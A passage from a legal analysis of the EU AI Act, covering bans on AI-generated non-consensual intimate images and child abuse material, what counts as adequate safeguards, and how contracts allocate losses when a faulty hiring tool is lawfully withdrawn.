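The exception in Article 25(2) also doesn't cover the supplier of a bare model in the main case. That supplier is subject to Article 25(4), which has no exception for companies that forbid high-risk use. A supplier whose policy bans hiring tools would say it never agreed to supply one, and would rather suspend the tool provider than sign an agreement to help it. A company that wants to build a hiring tool should first get the supplier's written permission.

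### Where a contractual ban is not enough

For one group of systems, forbidding a use doesn't protect the provider. Article 5(1)(ba) covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. Article 5(1)(bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, except where national law recognises a "without right" defence, for example for police work. Both provisions have applied since 2 December 2026.

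Under Article 5(1a), a provider can break the ban even if its system isn't meant to produce such output. This happens if users can predictably get the output without altering the system much and the safeguards are inadequate. The safeguards must reliably prevent the output and correct misuse that the provider observes or others report.

A photo editor might, if asked, alter an ordinary office picture to show a colleague undressed. Its terms forbid this, and the provider closes the account of every user it catches. The provider can argue that closing accounts corrects misuse, but it has done very little to prevent misuse. The provision requires *technical* measures as well as other safeguards, so a promise from users can't easily replace the technical measures.

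Recital 12 of the European Union's Omnibus supports this reading. It lists usage restrictions alongside cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output, detecting abuse and responding to reports. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. William Fry infers that a provider relying on contractual terms alone would struggle to show its safeguards are adequate. That seems right, though the recital doesn't rank the measures or require all of them.

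The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the bans took effect. According to *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*, they explain how the bans apply and supplement the Commission's existing guidelines on prohibited practices. The public can comment until 8 January 2027, and the draft may change before the Commission adopts it, so the wording of Article 5(1a) and the recital is a firmer basis for deciding how much weight usage restrictions carry. The same article quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, as saying that removing content after the harm is done is not nearly enough. Providers whose main safeguard is closing accounts should take that as a warning.

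Contract terms are still useful against users. A business breaks the ban if it uses a system to make such images, even if the system is lawful and has good safeguards. But the Act's duties for deployers do not apply to people acting in a purely personal capacity. If a teenager gets around the photo editor's filter to make such an image of a classmate, national criminal law may apply, and the provider can close his account under its terms without waiting for a prosecutor to act.

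### Who pays for a lawful withdrawal?

In the first version of the Dublin case, the provider switched its tool off for four weeks, as the Act required. It may still have broken its contracts. If it had promised the employers that the tool would be available 99.5% of the time, it fell far short.

The Act doesn't excuse the breach or determine who bears the loss, so both questions depend on the contract and national law. If each of the forty employers pays $500 a week in fees and spends an extra $3,000 in total on screening CVs by hand, the fees for the four weeks come to $80,000 and the extra work to $120,000.

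The provider would argue that it can't be liable for obeying the law. The employers would reply that the law required the withdrawal only because the tool was faulty, and that they had paid for one that worked. The employers probably have the better argument. Force majeure clauses excuse a party when an event prevents it from performing, but usually only if the event was beyond its control, and the provider wrote the biased instruction itself. The provider would have a better defence if it had followed an official standard that turned out to be inadequate, or if an authority had ordered the recall and the Commission later found it unjustified.

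The provider can recover little of this loss from its model supplier, which did nothing wrong in this case. If the model had caused the bias, the provider would need a contract term in which the supplier promised something about bias. Even then, under OpenAI's terms, a provider that had paid $60,000 in the past year could normally recover at most $60,000 of a $200,000 loss, and could not recover lost profits.

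The EU model clauses allocate only some of the costs of a fault. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the supplier can't charge extra for work that the clauses require, so it repairs the system at its own expense. It must also cover third-party claims over intellectual property, data protection or "equivalent rights", a term that might not include discrimination claims. The clauses don't address the cost of doing without the system during the repair.

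The parties can agree in advance on what each will owe if the tool is withdrawn, and the terms affect how they behave. A provider that owes heavy damages for every day offline has a reason to deny seeing a fault and keep the tool running. An employer that must keep paying during a withdrawal has a reason not to report a fault. A sensible compromise would stop the fees on the day the tool is switched off and not count a prompt withdrawal as a breach, but leave the provider liable for faults it knew about or should have found. No clause can oblige the provider to keep the tool running in violation of Article 20 or an authority's order.

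### Ending one customer's contract

Cancelling the Dublin employer's subscription in response to the complaint would protect that employer's applicants, but the duty in Article 20 concerns the system, which thirty-nine other employers would still be using. The provider would also lose the one customer that had checked the results, and the cancellation would look bad to an authority that already had the analyst's report.

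The same applies to the model supplier. If a fault in a general-purpose model with systemic risk creates such a risk, the supplier has to address it under Article 55 for every customer. Closing the tool provider's account would remove only one place where the fault appears.

The tool provider also still has duties after its supplier cuts it off. Even with the tool offline, it must report a serious incident by 25 January, and Article 18 of the AI Act requires it to keep the technical documentation available to authorities for ten years after the tool went on the market. It should therefore make sure it can still produce its test results and model records after its supplier account closes.
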